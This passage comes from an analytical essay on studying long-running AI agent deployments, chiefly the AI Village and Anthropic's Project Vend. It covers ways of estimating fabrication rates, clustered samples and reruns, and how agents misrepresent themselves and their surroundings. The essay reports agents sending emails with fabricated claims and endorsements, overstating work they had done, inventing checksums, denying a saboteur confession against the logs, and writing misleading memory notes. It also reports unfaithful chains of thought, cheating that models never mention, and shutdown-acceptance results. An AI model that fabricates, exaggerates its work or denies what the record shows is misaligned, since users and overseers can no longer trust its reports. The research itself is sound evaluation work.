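With 1,000 summaries, the bound is 0.3%, which allows for about 327 missed cases. The search might have found only 64 of 391 cases, or one in six. To show that the search had found at least half the cases, the reader would need to read about 5,100 unflagged summaries without finding a missed case. A second, deliberately loose search can reduce the work by collecting suspicious entries for people to read, but both searches may miss the same subtle cases, so people still need to read some at random.

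A fabrication rate depends on the denominator as much as on the count. Many of the 109,000 summaries must come from moments when the agent was scrolling or clicking and had nothing to make up. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes tests of 11 agents when fabrication was tempting, such as when a tool was broken or a file was unavailable. All of the agents tended to guess, simulate results or silently switch sources, then answer confidently. These tests also counted fabrication without stated intent, so the results aren't directly comparable with the Village's, but an agent can easily have a low rate per step and a high rate per blocked task. If, say, one Village summary in a hundred came from a moment when the agent lacked something it had to report, the 64 cases would amount to about 6% of those moments. AI Digest has not published a count of such moments.

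According to AI Digest's sample script, Claude agents in the dataset have said "genuinely" 2.3 times as often as all other agents combined. A researcher would need to divide each count by the number of words that group wrote before treating the difference as a trait of Claude models.

### Falsehoods without stated intent

Over two weeks, four Claude agents in the Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists promoting a benefits screening tool and a puzzle game. Tekofsky found that most of these emails contained false claims, though only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses. The charity Heifer International had turned the screening tool down, but the agents described this in their emails as an endorsement, and Claude Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it worldwide.

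Tekofsky looked through the agents' reasoning and found no stated intent to lie or exaggerate. Opus 4.1's memory contained both the rejection and another agent's claim that Heifer's reply was "social proof", but nothing linking the two. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented user numbers for the game, it wrote in its reasoning only that the email needed figures to show relevance. A search for stated intent would have missed all of this, even though one fortnight's emails included at least 150 with false claims, more than twice the number of cases in the whole review.

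Experiments on chains of thought suggest that such gaps are common. Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave DeepSeek R1 a set of 445 logic puzzles, some of them with hints. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of the helpful hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found misleading reasoning even on realistic prompts with no planted bias. In AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, every model tested for cheating attempted it, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought. AI Digest searched summaries of the reasoning, which may omit revealing sentences from the original.

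A better way to search for falsehoods would be to extract each factual statement from the agent's outgoing messages, look for support in its inbox, memory and screenshots, and count the statements that the record contradicts or doesn't support. This avoids guessing at intent, but it counts honest confusion together with lies. It also takes longer, because someone has to establish what information the agent had at the time.

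The logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and Kapoor and colleagues conclude that automated log analysis can never count as complete. They recommend publishing logs so that more people can examine them. AI Digest also offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to people who analyse the Village data, according to its *Interactive AI explainers* page.

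### Many entries from one history

Even a perfect search of the 109,000 summaries in the Village's logs would not yield independent observations, because each agent carries its memory forward and one false belief can affect hundreds of later steps. The claim about Heifer, for example, began when Claude Sonnet 4.5 misread the refusal and told the group that the charity had validated the tool. Counting every email as a separate test of honesty would give that one misreading far too much weight.

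The probability of a falsehood can also change during a run. In the emails about the puzzle game, most of the agents started out accurate and drifted into false claims after about five to ten messages, so a test that stopped at the fifth email would have made them look honest.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for clustered data of this kind. If each agent contributes *m* entries, the *effective sample size* is

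*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how much more alike two entries from one agent are than two entries from different agents. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if an agent's entries are all the same. The Village had hosted 19 models by the end of 2025. If the 109,000 summaries came from them in equal shares, each contributed about 5,700.

| ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 109,000 |
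| 0.01 | about 1,870 |
| 0.1 | about 190 |
| 1 | 19 |

Nobody has published a value of ρ for the Village, but even a very small one would remove most of the apparent sample. Nineteen may still overstate the number of independent observations, since the agents talk to each other all day. For questions about how a group develops, the sample size is one, because there is only one Village.

The rule of three fails for a single continuous run for the same reason. Suppose one agent takes 50,000 actions over twelve weeks and never deletes someone else's file. Treating the actions as independent gives an upper bound of about one deletion in 17,000 actions. But the agent may have written "never delete anything" in its memory on the second day and followed that note ever since, and another instance of the same model might never write it. For estimating the share of deployments that would include a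 deletion, the sample size is one. With *n* independent runs and no deletions, the exact upper bound on that share at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 0.95 for a single run.

| Independent runs without the event | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300% (meaningless) | 95% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

The random reading of unflagged summaries doesn't have this problem, because the random draw makes the trials independent. But it only supports a claim about that log, not about what the same models would do in a second Village.

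Researchers can get more independent histories by pooling many short runs, as OpenAI does when it replays separate conversations. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) starts from 345,667 published agent runs on 21 benchmarks. Its team took at most 30 runs from each group so that no heavily tested combination would dominate, leaving 27,803 runs from 80 models. This sample is far better for comparing models than one long deployment. It is of little use for studying what agents do after eight weeks together, since the runs come from benchmark tasks and the team excluded those with several agents.

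### Rerunning part of a deployment

Researchers can investigate why an agent behaved as it did in a long deployment by rerunning parts of the deployment. The simplest approach is to start several fresh instances with empty memories and the same goal. AI Digest did this informally when it asked agents with fresh memories to make a personal website, and o3 invented a person, Alex Doe, as the subject of its site. Accumulated notes can't explain that, because o3 had none. At the Village's estimated cost of a little under $8 per agent-hour, running 30 fresh instances for 20 hours each would cost about $4,800. If none of them showed the behaviour, the upper bound on how often it occurs would be roughly 10% of such runs.

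Some habits take weeks to develop and may never appear in fresh instances. To study them, researchers can *restart from a saved memory*. They might start ten copies of an agent from its memory on a given day, and ten more from the same memory with one suspicious entry removed. If only the unedited copies show the habit, the entry is probably part of the cause. This would be a good test of Gemini 2.5 Pro's false beliefs about its computer. It would show how often that memory leads to the behaviour, but not how often the model ends up with such a memory. The restart is also incomplete, because websites, inboxes and the other agents will have changed.

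A *solo rerun* removes the influence of other agents. AI Digest has tried a few, and it also repeated the games contest without shared chat. It hasn't published a solo rerun for the false emails, but the two outreach campaigns can be roughly compared. The false claims about the screening tool came partly from Sonnet 4.5's misleading report to the group. The Claude agents also invented endorsements and user numbers for the puzzle game, where there was no such report, so the spread of one agent's mistake can't fully explain the false claims.

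Researchers can also *swap only the model*, keeping the same memory, prompt, tools and goal. A difference between the two sets of runs then comes from the model, or from how it handles notes that another model wrote. The older model must still be available. *Emergence World* (2026), the paper on Emergence AI's simulated-town platform, provides the prompts, configuration and logs needed to repeat its comparison of models, but warns that exact repeats depend on vendors keeping the same versions online. Where a vendor has retired a version, the paper's team names the closest successor, which allows only an approximate repeat.

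### OpenLife's six agents

Some changes are too gradual to find by searching for single incidents. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) measured two such changes in six agents that ran for about twelve weeks without an assigned task. Each agent had a budget for its model calls and would stop operating if the budget ran out. The researchers had roughly 10,500 Discord messages and 70,000 turns of session logs.

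The researchers first measured how often the agents acted on their own initiative. They classed a Discord message as a *reaction* if a person or another agent had written within the previous 15 minutes, and as *spontaneous* otherwise. At first, almost all the agents' messages were reactions. Spontaneous messages increased steeply from late April and came to make up most of the total.

The 15-minute rule is easy to apply to thousands of messages, but it misclassifies some in both directions. Because the agents wake on a schedule, one may answer a question that is an hour old, and the rule counts that answer as spontaneous. It also counts a message that raises a new subject in a busy channel as a reaction. The measured share of spontaneous messages also depends on traffic. Total message volume fell after 9 May, when the researchers put the agents on an allowance of $15 a day. In a quieter channel,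 fewer messages follow another within 15 minutes, which could keep the spontaneous share high even if the agents' habits stayed the same. Repeating the analysis with windows of five minutes and an hour, and having people classify a sample by content, would show how much these problems affect the results.

The researchers had also changed the system shortly before the increase. The default prompt had described the agent as a personal assistant with "no independent goals" and encouraged it to stay silent when idle. In late April they removed these instructions, described the agent as artificial life instead, and relabelled the "Assistant" and "User" roles in its transcripts as "Self" and "Other". Their graphs mark such changes with dashed lines, which they call temporal and not causal markers. They are right to be cautious, because they made several changes within weeks of each other, kept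 adding tools, and had no comparison group on the old prompt. They think the new prompt plausibly caused much of the shift, but say they can't cleanly separate its effect from behaviour that emerged by itself. A causal claim would have been better supported if they had changed the prompt for three randomly chosen agents a few weeks before the other three.

Their other measure was how easily one could tell the agents' writing apart. A language model converted each text into 768 numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar content lie close together. The researchers then calculated a *silhouette score*. For each text, let *a* be its average distance from the same agent's other texts, and *b* its average distance from the texts of the nearest other agent. The score is

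(*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*,

averaged over all texts. It runs from −1 to 1. A text with *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.5 scores 0.2, while a text that is equally far from both groups scores 0.

The score for texts the agents wrote without an incoming message was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and then settled well above its starting level. The score for Discord conversation stayed near zero throughout. Masumori and colleagues used equal sample sizes in each six-day period, so the fall in volume can't explain the trend. They interpret the result as a difference in the agents' concerns and activities, not as evidence of stable personalities. By then one agent was writing essays, another had composed over a thousand pieces of music and a third was making animations from text characters, and an embedding based on content would easily pick up such differences.

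The six agents also ran on different models (two on Claude, two on Gemini, one on GPT and one on Gemma), so some of the separation may come from the models. A fixed difference in style alone wouldn't explain a score that starts near zero and rises, but the April prompt change may have made existing differences more visible. The researchers could check this with the data they already have by calculating the score separately for the two Claude agents and the two Gemini agents. If the agents within each pair also moved apart, their separate histories would be the more likely explanation.

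## What deployment shows about how models represent themselves

An agent can be wrong about itself in at least three ways. It can be wrong about what kind of thing it is, for example when it offers to deliver a parcel in person. It can be unclear about which entity it is, since "I" might refer to the model, to one running instance or to a character in the prompt. It can also be wrong about what it has done or can do. Deployments have produced examples of all three, but the evidence varies in quality. Logs can show whether an agent completed fifty tests, but researchers have to infer what "I" refers to from what the agent writes and chooses.

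### Agents that took themselves for people

The most detailed case comes from the shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with help from the evaluation company Andon Labs. The part of the prompt reproduced in Anthropic's *Project Vend* described the agent as the owner of a vending machine and gave it a name, an email address and a "home office", but also included the line "You are a digital agent". The agent also kept its own notes.

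On the afternoon of 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon Simpsons, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and the agent tried to send a string of emails to Anthropic's security team.

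The agent eventually noticed that it was 1 April. Its notes then recorded a meeting with the security team, at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke to believe it was a person. No such meeting took place. The agent gave this explanation to the staff and stopped claiming to be a person.

The prompt included the fact that the agent was digital, so missing information can't explain the episode. The rest of the prompt mostly described a job that people do, which may have encouraged the model to write as a person. The recovery was as odd as the lapse, because the agent relied on a false memory of what had happened to it to reach the correct conclusion about what it was. An observer who only checked whether it still claimed to be human would have thought the problem was solved. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode, but mentions that the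 set-up was partly deceptive, since the researchers had told the agent it was using email when it was using the workplace chat service Slack.

In early 2025, agents in the AI Village also occasionally mistook themselves for humans. Tekofsky reports that they planned events and experiments that they would attend in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes the agents' attempt to organise a public reading of a story they had written. They wanted to phone a library about a room, but none of them had a phone or a voice. Claude Opus 4 worked out that it couldn't make the call, Sonnet 3.7 asked staff to make it, and OpenAI's o3 insisted that it was handling it. At various points, o3 also falsely claimed to have a phone, a budget and a "personal alumni slack".

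Sonnet 3.7 took part in both projects within a few months. In the shop it claimed to be wearing a blazer, but in the Village it asked for help with a phone call, and AI Digest noticed that the Claude agents tended to hesitate before declaring on sign-up forms that they weren't robots. The model's claim to be human therefore seems to depend more on particular circumstances than on a fixed belief. Sonnet 3.7 also called itself Claude Sinclair, and o3 briefly went by Olivia Zhao, but these names are even weaker evidence of such a belief because many websites require a name to open an account.

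*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, which requires simulating the people and characters in it. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Since the model builds the Assistant largely out of human characters, it sometimes writes as if the Assistant were human. Besides the blazer, Marks and colleagues cite o3's claims to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made mistakes copying a number from the screen. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors".

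A model can also borrow its description of itself as a machine from the text it was trained on. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model gave the goal as making paperclips, the stock example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI. They think it very unlikely that training had given Claude that goal. So an agent that correctly calls itself an AI has not necessarily shown more self-knowledge than one that falsely claims to own a tie.

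Newer agents may make fewer mistakes of this kind. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources such as a phone. The later agents suspected that they were in a test or a simulation, but this is a belief about their surroundings rather than about themselves.

### Model, instance or character

Act I, a Discord community in which people and models talked as equals, is the main source for the idea that agents running on one model may see themselves as one being. On the project's Manifund page, the organiser, who goes by ampdot, claims that agents running on the same model, especially Claude Opus, identified with each other as "a single collective agent", even though they had different names and prompts and nobody had told them that they shared a model. At the time, the agents carried no history from one channel to another, and no exchange between models ran unattended.

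This is one line in a funding application, with no count of how often the agents did this and no comparison with agents on different models in the same conversation. Ampdot also lists cases of agents taking on each other's personalities, such as models without assistant training that picked up refusals from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One agent's remark that "we are the same" could have spread through a channel just as easily. The collective may also have been small. In a comment on the same page, ampdot names only two characters besides Claude itself, Keltham and January, that were running on Claude 3 Opus at that point.

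If Opus agents had called themselves one being in several separate channels where nobody had raised the idea, copying within a conversation couldn't have explained it. Ampdot doesn't report whether this happened.

Hao and Ho (2026) tested five models under controlled conditions in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They described to each model a second deployment running elsewhere with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether it considered that deployment to be itself. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. Sharing parameters is evidently not enough to make these models identify with a copy, which counts against the simplest version of ampdot's claim. This result doesn't refute the claim, because none of the five was a Claude model and each answered isolated questions instead of talking in a group for hours.

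Hao and Ho then trained each model further on 1,200 short questions and answers about what "I" refers to and when that thing ends. The answers expressed no wishes, values or plans. One version of each model learned that it was its parameters, another that it was the running process, and so on. The researchers then proposed to shut the model down and give its work to a replacement.

| What the model learned to call "I" | An identical copy is "me" | Accepts shutdown if an identical copy takes over | Accepts shutdown if an unrelated model takes over |
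|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its parameters | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its objective | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| The running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Learning plain statements of fact about identity changed what the models chose. A model that had learned to equate itself with its parameters usually accepted shutdown if the same parameters kept running elsewhere, and usually refused otherwise. All the versions that could exist in several places at once also approved making a copy of themselves 42% to 53% of the time, up from 15%, although the copy served no purpose.

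These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, from a single training run per version. If a model has learned "you end when that tensor no longer exists", its answers may simply follow from that premise. The result should still worry anyone who writes prompts for long deployments, because a casual line about what the agent is might have similar effects. This is a guess, since Hao and Ho tested training, not prompts.

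Some models can also be wrong about which company made them. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found that GPT-4o corrected users who addressed it as a model from the wrong family, but was easier to convince that it was Claude. Google's gemini-2.0-flash showed similar confusion. Models assigned a false identity tended to favour the brand they identified as their own, most of all when it was Claude. It is unclear whether identifying as Claude led them to favour Claude, or the other way round.

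### Identity kept in notes

Kozobarich explains that the prompt tells each agent in the Village who it is at the start of every session, and that some agents repeat the information in their memory. An agent that gives its name correctly has therefore shown that it can read this information. The memory file in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a profile of one agent, opens with a section called "IDENTITY & BOOT", and those in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* and *Claude Opus 4.7* open in much the same way. These sections consist largely of email addresses, schedules and links to code repositories, so what an agent carries from one day to the next looks more like practical information for its work than a personality.

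The notes can be very short. When staff asked the agents to improve their memories, Opus 4.5 cut its file from about 7,000 words to 500 and Sonnet 4.5 cut its file from 18,000 to 823, according to a timeline entry written by a language model for AI Digest. Many agents moved the rest to outside repositories. An agent can use that record of its past only if it looks it up, and Kozobarich finds that the Village's agents write exhaustive records and then rarely return to them.

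The agents describe this situation quite well. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote that it would read its own memory the next day "and I will believe it". Opus 4.5 wrote, "I inherit myself in summary form." Both remarks are accurate, but an agent can make them without introspection, because it writes the summaries and finds them in its prompt. The insight also doesn't protect the agents from error. Agents once spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated, and when people told them it didn't exist, they took the correction for gaslighting. An Opus 4.5 agent later called the incident "a formative moment" in a history it wrote of the Village.

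Opus 4.6 began a "memory palace" on its own initiative. Its 44,363 rooms record events, conversations and reflections on what memory is, but many of the memories are distorted or missing. Because the record is so large and orderly, a researcher might easily mistake it for an accurate autobiography. Comparing 100 randomly chosen rooms with the logs would give the share of distorted rooms to within about ten percentage points.

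### What an agent has done and can do

Claims about accomplishments are the easiest of the three to test, and many turn out to be false. When the Village's agents were testing themselves on a benchmark they had designed, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed over 50 tests but had done only a fraction of them. Tekofsky considers such exaggeration a habit of the Claude agents. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, OpenAI's o4-mini announced on its first day that the group's story was about 4,500 words long, though it had never opened the story. A language model wrote that account too, but the account includes a staff member's message telling o4-mini to stop making things up.

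The contact list of 93 people that o3 invented shows how agents can produce apparent evidence for work that was never done. When o3 asked Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, Sonnet 3.7 created an empty file with a suitable name. Later, o3 reported checksums, which are fingerprints calculated from a file's contents, for files that didn't exist. The agents kept searching for four days, although several people told them that there was no list. A staff member then explained that one of the agents had probably hallucinated it and that all of them had then written it into their memories.

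In two cases from 2026, agents gave real numbers the wrong name, which is harder to spot than an invented file. Opus 4.7 reported a figure for daily active users (DAU) that was really a count of all the signals its website had received. It had no way to tell one visitor from another. When its peers caught the mistake, it admitted that it "never verified the word matched the measurement". Opus 4.5's goal was to gain subscribers, but it kept reporting views. Two cases are too few to show that this kind of error is replacing the older kind.

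Both agents explained their mistakes clearly afterwards, but this didn't always improve their behaviour. AI Digest describes Opus 4.7 as talented at diagnosing itself but poor at changing its behaviour before the goal ends. An employee asked the shop agent why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent agreed that this was an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

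Agents can also deny things they have done. In a game in which some agents secretly played saboteurs, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in a public progress update that it was a saboteur, then denied having revealed anything. When Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Kozobarich reports that the other agents began to doubt the logs, and that the agent that had spotted the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

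An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) suggests how a model may judge whether an earlier statement was its own. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called the word an accident. In other trials, Lindsey also added the model's internal pattern for "bread" to its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) at a point before the word appeared. The model then accepted the word as intended. Its answer depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text.

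This kind of check works only while the earlier text is still in the context window. After the scaffold condenses an agent's memory and starts a new session, the old activations are gone and only the notes remain. An agent asked about last week's work then knows little more about it than a stranger reading the same notes would, so a researcher can learn very little from how confident the agent is.

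### Separating the explanations

An agent's statement about itself may come from a stable self-model, a role the model is playing, imitation of training text, or an error in the agent's memory. These causes can combine. The shop agent claimed an address from a cartoon and clothes that fit some idea of a businessman, and the story may have lasted overnight because it was in the agent's notes. Different observations would support each explanation.

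| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Stable self-model | Fresh instances with different prompts describe themselves in the same way, and choose accordingly even when it costs them something |
| Role-play | The description changes with the role in the prompt, and the model's activations move away from its usual character |
| Imitation of training text | The model gives the same description whether or not the state it describes is present |
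| Error preserved in memory | The claim disappears when researchers delete the entry that contains it |

Lindsey's other experiments address whether models' self-reports are just imitation. He requires that a self-report be accurate, that it change when the internal state changes, and that the model not simply infer it from its own output. If a model calls itself a transformer because it learned to do so, the report is accurate but fails the second requirement. To test the requirements, Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey warns that the models may have made up any further details they gave about the experience.

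*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats this test on models whose parameters are public, and its results show that at least one narrow kind of self-report is more than imitation. Google's Gemma3-27B detected some of the injected concepts and, with the standard prompt, never reported one that wasn't there. The version of Gemma without assistant training reported an injected concept about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, as we would expect from imitation. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to tell the difference first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and training on good examples alone didn't produce it.

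The ability to detect injected thoughts also depends on the role the model is playing. Gemma was most reliable in the ordinary format of a user talking to an assistant. When the researchers presented the same exchange as a conversation between two named characters, or as a scene in a story, it reported thoughts that nobody had injected. An agent that has taken on the role of a shopkeeper may report its own state less reliably for the same reason, though nobody has tested this in a deployment. There is also reason to doubt a model's denials, because refusal training seems to have taught Gemma to deny noticing things that it had registered. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports rose from zero to 7.3%.

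Role-play can also be measured in a model's activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 characters and recorded their average activations for each. The difference between these and the same models' normal activations gave a direction that indicates how far a model is from its usual Assistant character. When they pushed a model away from the Assistant along this direction, it became more likely to identify as something else, and with a stronger push its replies often became mystical and theatrical. The models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and practical questions, but drifted away in conversations that pressed them to reflect on their own workings.

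These results suggest that drift was likely in Act I, since its members spent a lot of time discussing what language models are. In two of the three models, Lu and colleagues found a second direction that runs from collective characters, such as a swarm or a hive, to individual ones, such as a teenager. Agents that say "We are one mind" may therefore be playing a kind of character the models had already learned. Researchers could test this by measuring whether agents move in the collective direction when they say it. They could also add an agent that runs on a different model but imitates Opus's style. If the Opus agents accepted it as one of themselves, they would be responding to style rather than a shared identity.

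The drift also makes it risky to interview an agent during a deployment, because questions about its nature may move it out of the character being studied. It is safer to save the agent's memory, start a few copies from it and interview the copies.

Restarting the agent from saved notes would also help to explain the shop episode. Anthropic could run copies from the notes of the evening of 31 March, some with the conversation with Sarah and some without it, to see whether that entry led the agent to claim to be human. Other copies could run with a prompt that describes the agent as software that manages a shop for its owner, to test the influence of the role. Setting the date to 2 April would show whether the agent could recover without being able to explain the episode as an April Fool's joke.

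On present evidence, role-play that draws on human characters is the best explanation for agents that claim to be people, and an error preserved in memory explains much of the search for the contact list. The case for a stable self-model is weak, since Sonnet 3.7 behaved differently in the shop and in the Village. Hao and Ho's results suggest that developers could train a model to have one, perhaps without intending to. Overstated results are harder to explain. Opus 4 may have exaggerated because its training rewarded reports of success, or because it lost count when the scaffold condensed its memory. Asking an agent for its tally just before and just after the scaffold condenses its memory would help distinguish these explanations, because a count that is already too high beforehand can't have been caused by that round of condensing.

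## What deployment shows about how models represent their environment

Researchers can check an agent's beliefs about its surroundings more easily than its beliefs about itself, because a file or a bank account either exists or doesn't. When they find a false belief, they still have to work out its cause. In a failure of *perception*, the agent misreads what is in front of it, for example when it clicks beside a button without detecting the miss. In a failure of *memory*, its notes omit or distort earlier information. In a failure of *inference*, it draws the wrong conclusion from what it observes, for example that a button is broken because clicking it did nothing. Agents also sometimes invent things that no observation supports.

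### Tracing the list of 93 people

The contact list that o3 invented is a good case for learning to trace a false belief, because nobody disputes that the list never existed. In May and June 2025, the Village's four agents were trying to gather 100 people in San Francisco to celebrate a story the agents had written.

Tracing a belief starts with finding its earliest mention in any record and what the agent had on its screen at that moment. AI Digest's two accounts differ on when o3 first mentioned a 93-person mailing list. In the recap, o3 brings it up "for no apparent reason" after the agents have chosen a park and opened a sign-up form. The timeline dates the list to day 63, about a week before the park and the form. If the form came first, o3 may have misread something about the sign-ups instead of making up the list from nothing. The recap is probably the better source because a language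 model wrote the timeline, but anyone with access to the dataset could check the order by searching for the first "93".

The next step is to compare successive versions of each agent's memory. The staff member who eventually explained the mistake said that all the agents had recorded it. The scaffold probably made these entries hard to correct, because they were reloaded with the memory in every session, while a viewer's correction would soon drop out of the recent chat unless the agent wrote it down.

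To find out which agents adopted the belief and why, researchers can look for each agent's first mention of it and check what that agent had just read. Tekofsky attributes the spread to sycophantic agreement, meaning that the agents tended to go along with one another. The agents also had an empty file that Sonnet 3.7 had created under the list's name, and they assumed its contents had gone missing rather than that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and got the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk. Sonnet 3.7 added three venues, and o3 added some local media outlets. A rebuilt list is more dangerous than an empty file because an agent that finds it a month later can't easily tell that there was no original.

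Agreement can't be the whole explanation, because during the same project Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed the other agents a real picture for the story and all of them ignored it. AI Digest doesn't know why only some information enters the agents' collective memory.

The agents spent four days searching at two hours a day, and that eight-hour total fits Tekofsky's figure of more than eight hours per agent. Together they spent 32 agent-hours on the search, about a sixth of their time on the whole project. Meanwhile, they neglected the real sign-ups. According to the timeline, Opus 4 opened the form two days before the event and found that eight people had already registered.

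It is unclear what corrected the belief. Several viewers had told the agents that the list didn't exist, with no effect. The staff member's message on day 73 also explained why the agents remembered the list, which may have made the correction easier to accept, but neither account shows that this message ended the search. To find out, a researcher would have to check whether the entry disappeared from all four memories afterwards and whether it came back.

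### Resources that agents did not have

o3 had started the same project by inventing a budget. Over the next 26 days, the agents sent eight emails to venues, only one of them from o3. Sonnet 3.7 was already negotiating with a venue when it learned that the room would cost $7,500. o3's imaginary phone caused less trouble, because the other agents didn't rely on it.

When an agent invents a resource, the error can go unnoticed until someone, possibly a person outside the project, tries to use it. Anthropic reports that the agent in Project Vend, which took payments through the app Venmo, for a time told customers to send money to an account it had hallucinated. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone did. Researchers can catch such errors earlier by comparing the accounts, funds and devices an agent mentions with a list of what it actually has.

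Tekofsky found that GPT-5.2 doesn't share o3's habit, which is encouraging. But OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only in December 2025, so it had spent far less time in the Village than o3 when she wrote her report.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the broken computer

In the summer of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks of the merchandise contest convinced that software faults had trapped it. AI Digest later published the agent's own account, *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, with corrections from the staff, so readers can compare what the agent believed with what happened.

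| Gemini 2.5 Pro's account | The staff's corrections |
|---|---|
| A bug in Firefox's password manager blocked a sign-up form | The password manager was not at fault |
| A "Publish" button stopped responding, and a paint program kept opening | Most of these "bugs" were misclicks or wrongly completed fields |
| The terminal broke | The terminal did have a real fault at one point |
| It couldn't email anyone for help | It emailed the helpdesk and ignored the reply |
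| It had one day left to list its T-shirt | It uploaded the T-shirt with five days to spare |

On day 99, about six days after its shop opened, the agent published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help" on a public website. The next day, the staff showed the agent that it was misusing the tool that finds a button's position on the screen, and restarted its computer.

The agent first failed to perceive that its clicks were missing their targets. It then inferred that the software was faulty and saved that conclusion in its memory, which made the next missed click look like further proof. The one real fault in the terminal must have made this theory more convincing.

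The agent accepted the staff's explanation only briefly. In its account, it wrote that its own misclicks had caused the problem, but then blamed "more bugs" for its choice of another shop and proposed giving its $22 profit to a project for more stable browsers. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, two regular viewers of the Village, describes a similar cycle some months later. Gemini 2.5 Pro had led the other agents through a week of debugging in which they documented 26 bugs. In December, a staff member told them that most were user error. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded this in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation" and accepted that its theories were wrong. During a chess tournament, however, it again reported "game-breaking bugs", and it withdrew when the staff suggested a workaround.

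Kozobarich and Horwitz also report that the Claude agents gradually came to believe the bugs were real and stopped attempting some tasks. They call their article far from rigorous, and the agents also shared some real technical problems, so it is unclear how much of this Gemini caused. The Village now usually has two chat rooms, so AI Digest could compare how often Claude agents report bugs with and without Gemini 2.5 Pro in the room.

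In June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" claiming that an intelligent adversary was working through its computer. By then it could treat almost anything as evidence of the adversary. When a web search for firewall tools worked normally, it concluded that the wording of its query had got past the adversary's filter.

The staff asked the other agents to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), another summary written by a language model, describes how the agents persuaded Gemini to run two simple tests before it changed any firewall settings. Gemini fetched a web page and simulated installing a program. Both worked, and it withdrew the theory. Claude Opus 4.6 also pointed out that the blocked connections were ordinary firewall behaviour.

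AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that recovery took nine minutes, although the timeline places the tests about an hour after the staff's request. A week later, the correction was still in the agent's memory. The agent had gone back to working on assigned goals but was no better at them, and it now blamed its problems on bugs instead of an enemy.

The most recent record is AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile written by a language model that covers events up to November 2026. According to the profile, the retraction "didn't hold for long". The agent twice panicked because it thought all its code repositories had vanished, when it had only misread a command's output. It reported that a website's search was "completely broken" and later conceded that its test was flawed. Some of its difficulties with typing and browsing were real, but it still tended to blame the tool before checking.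 Editing the agent's memory can remove a false explanation, but the model keeps making the same mistakes on screen and then has to come up with a new explanation.

### How far Gemini 3 Pro differed

Tekofsky reports that Gemini 3 Pro keeps working through setbacks without expressing distress. Kozobarich and Horwitz agree that it is more competent, but they also found it suspicious of its surroundings and wrote that the Village "evolves specific resistances" against it. The model therefore seems to have improved more in how it responds to obstacles than in what it believes about them.

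When a staff member told the agents that Gemini models were especially likely to mistake their own errors for bugs, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the apparent bugs. The volunteer's test pointed to user error. But Gemini 3 Pro recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself through careful testing, and it didn't mention the staff member. Anyone reading only its notes would conclude that it was good at catching its own mistakes.

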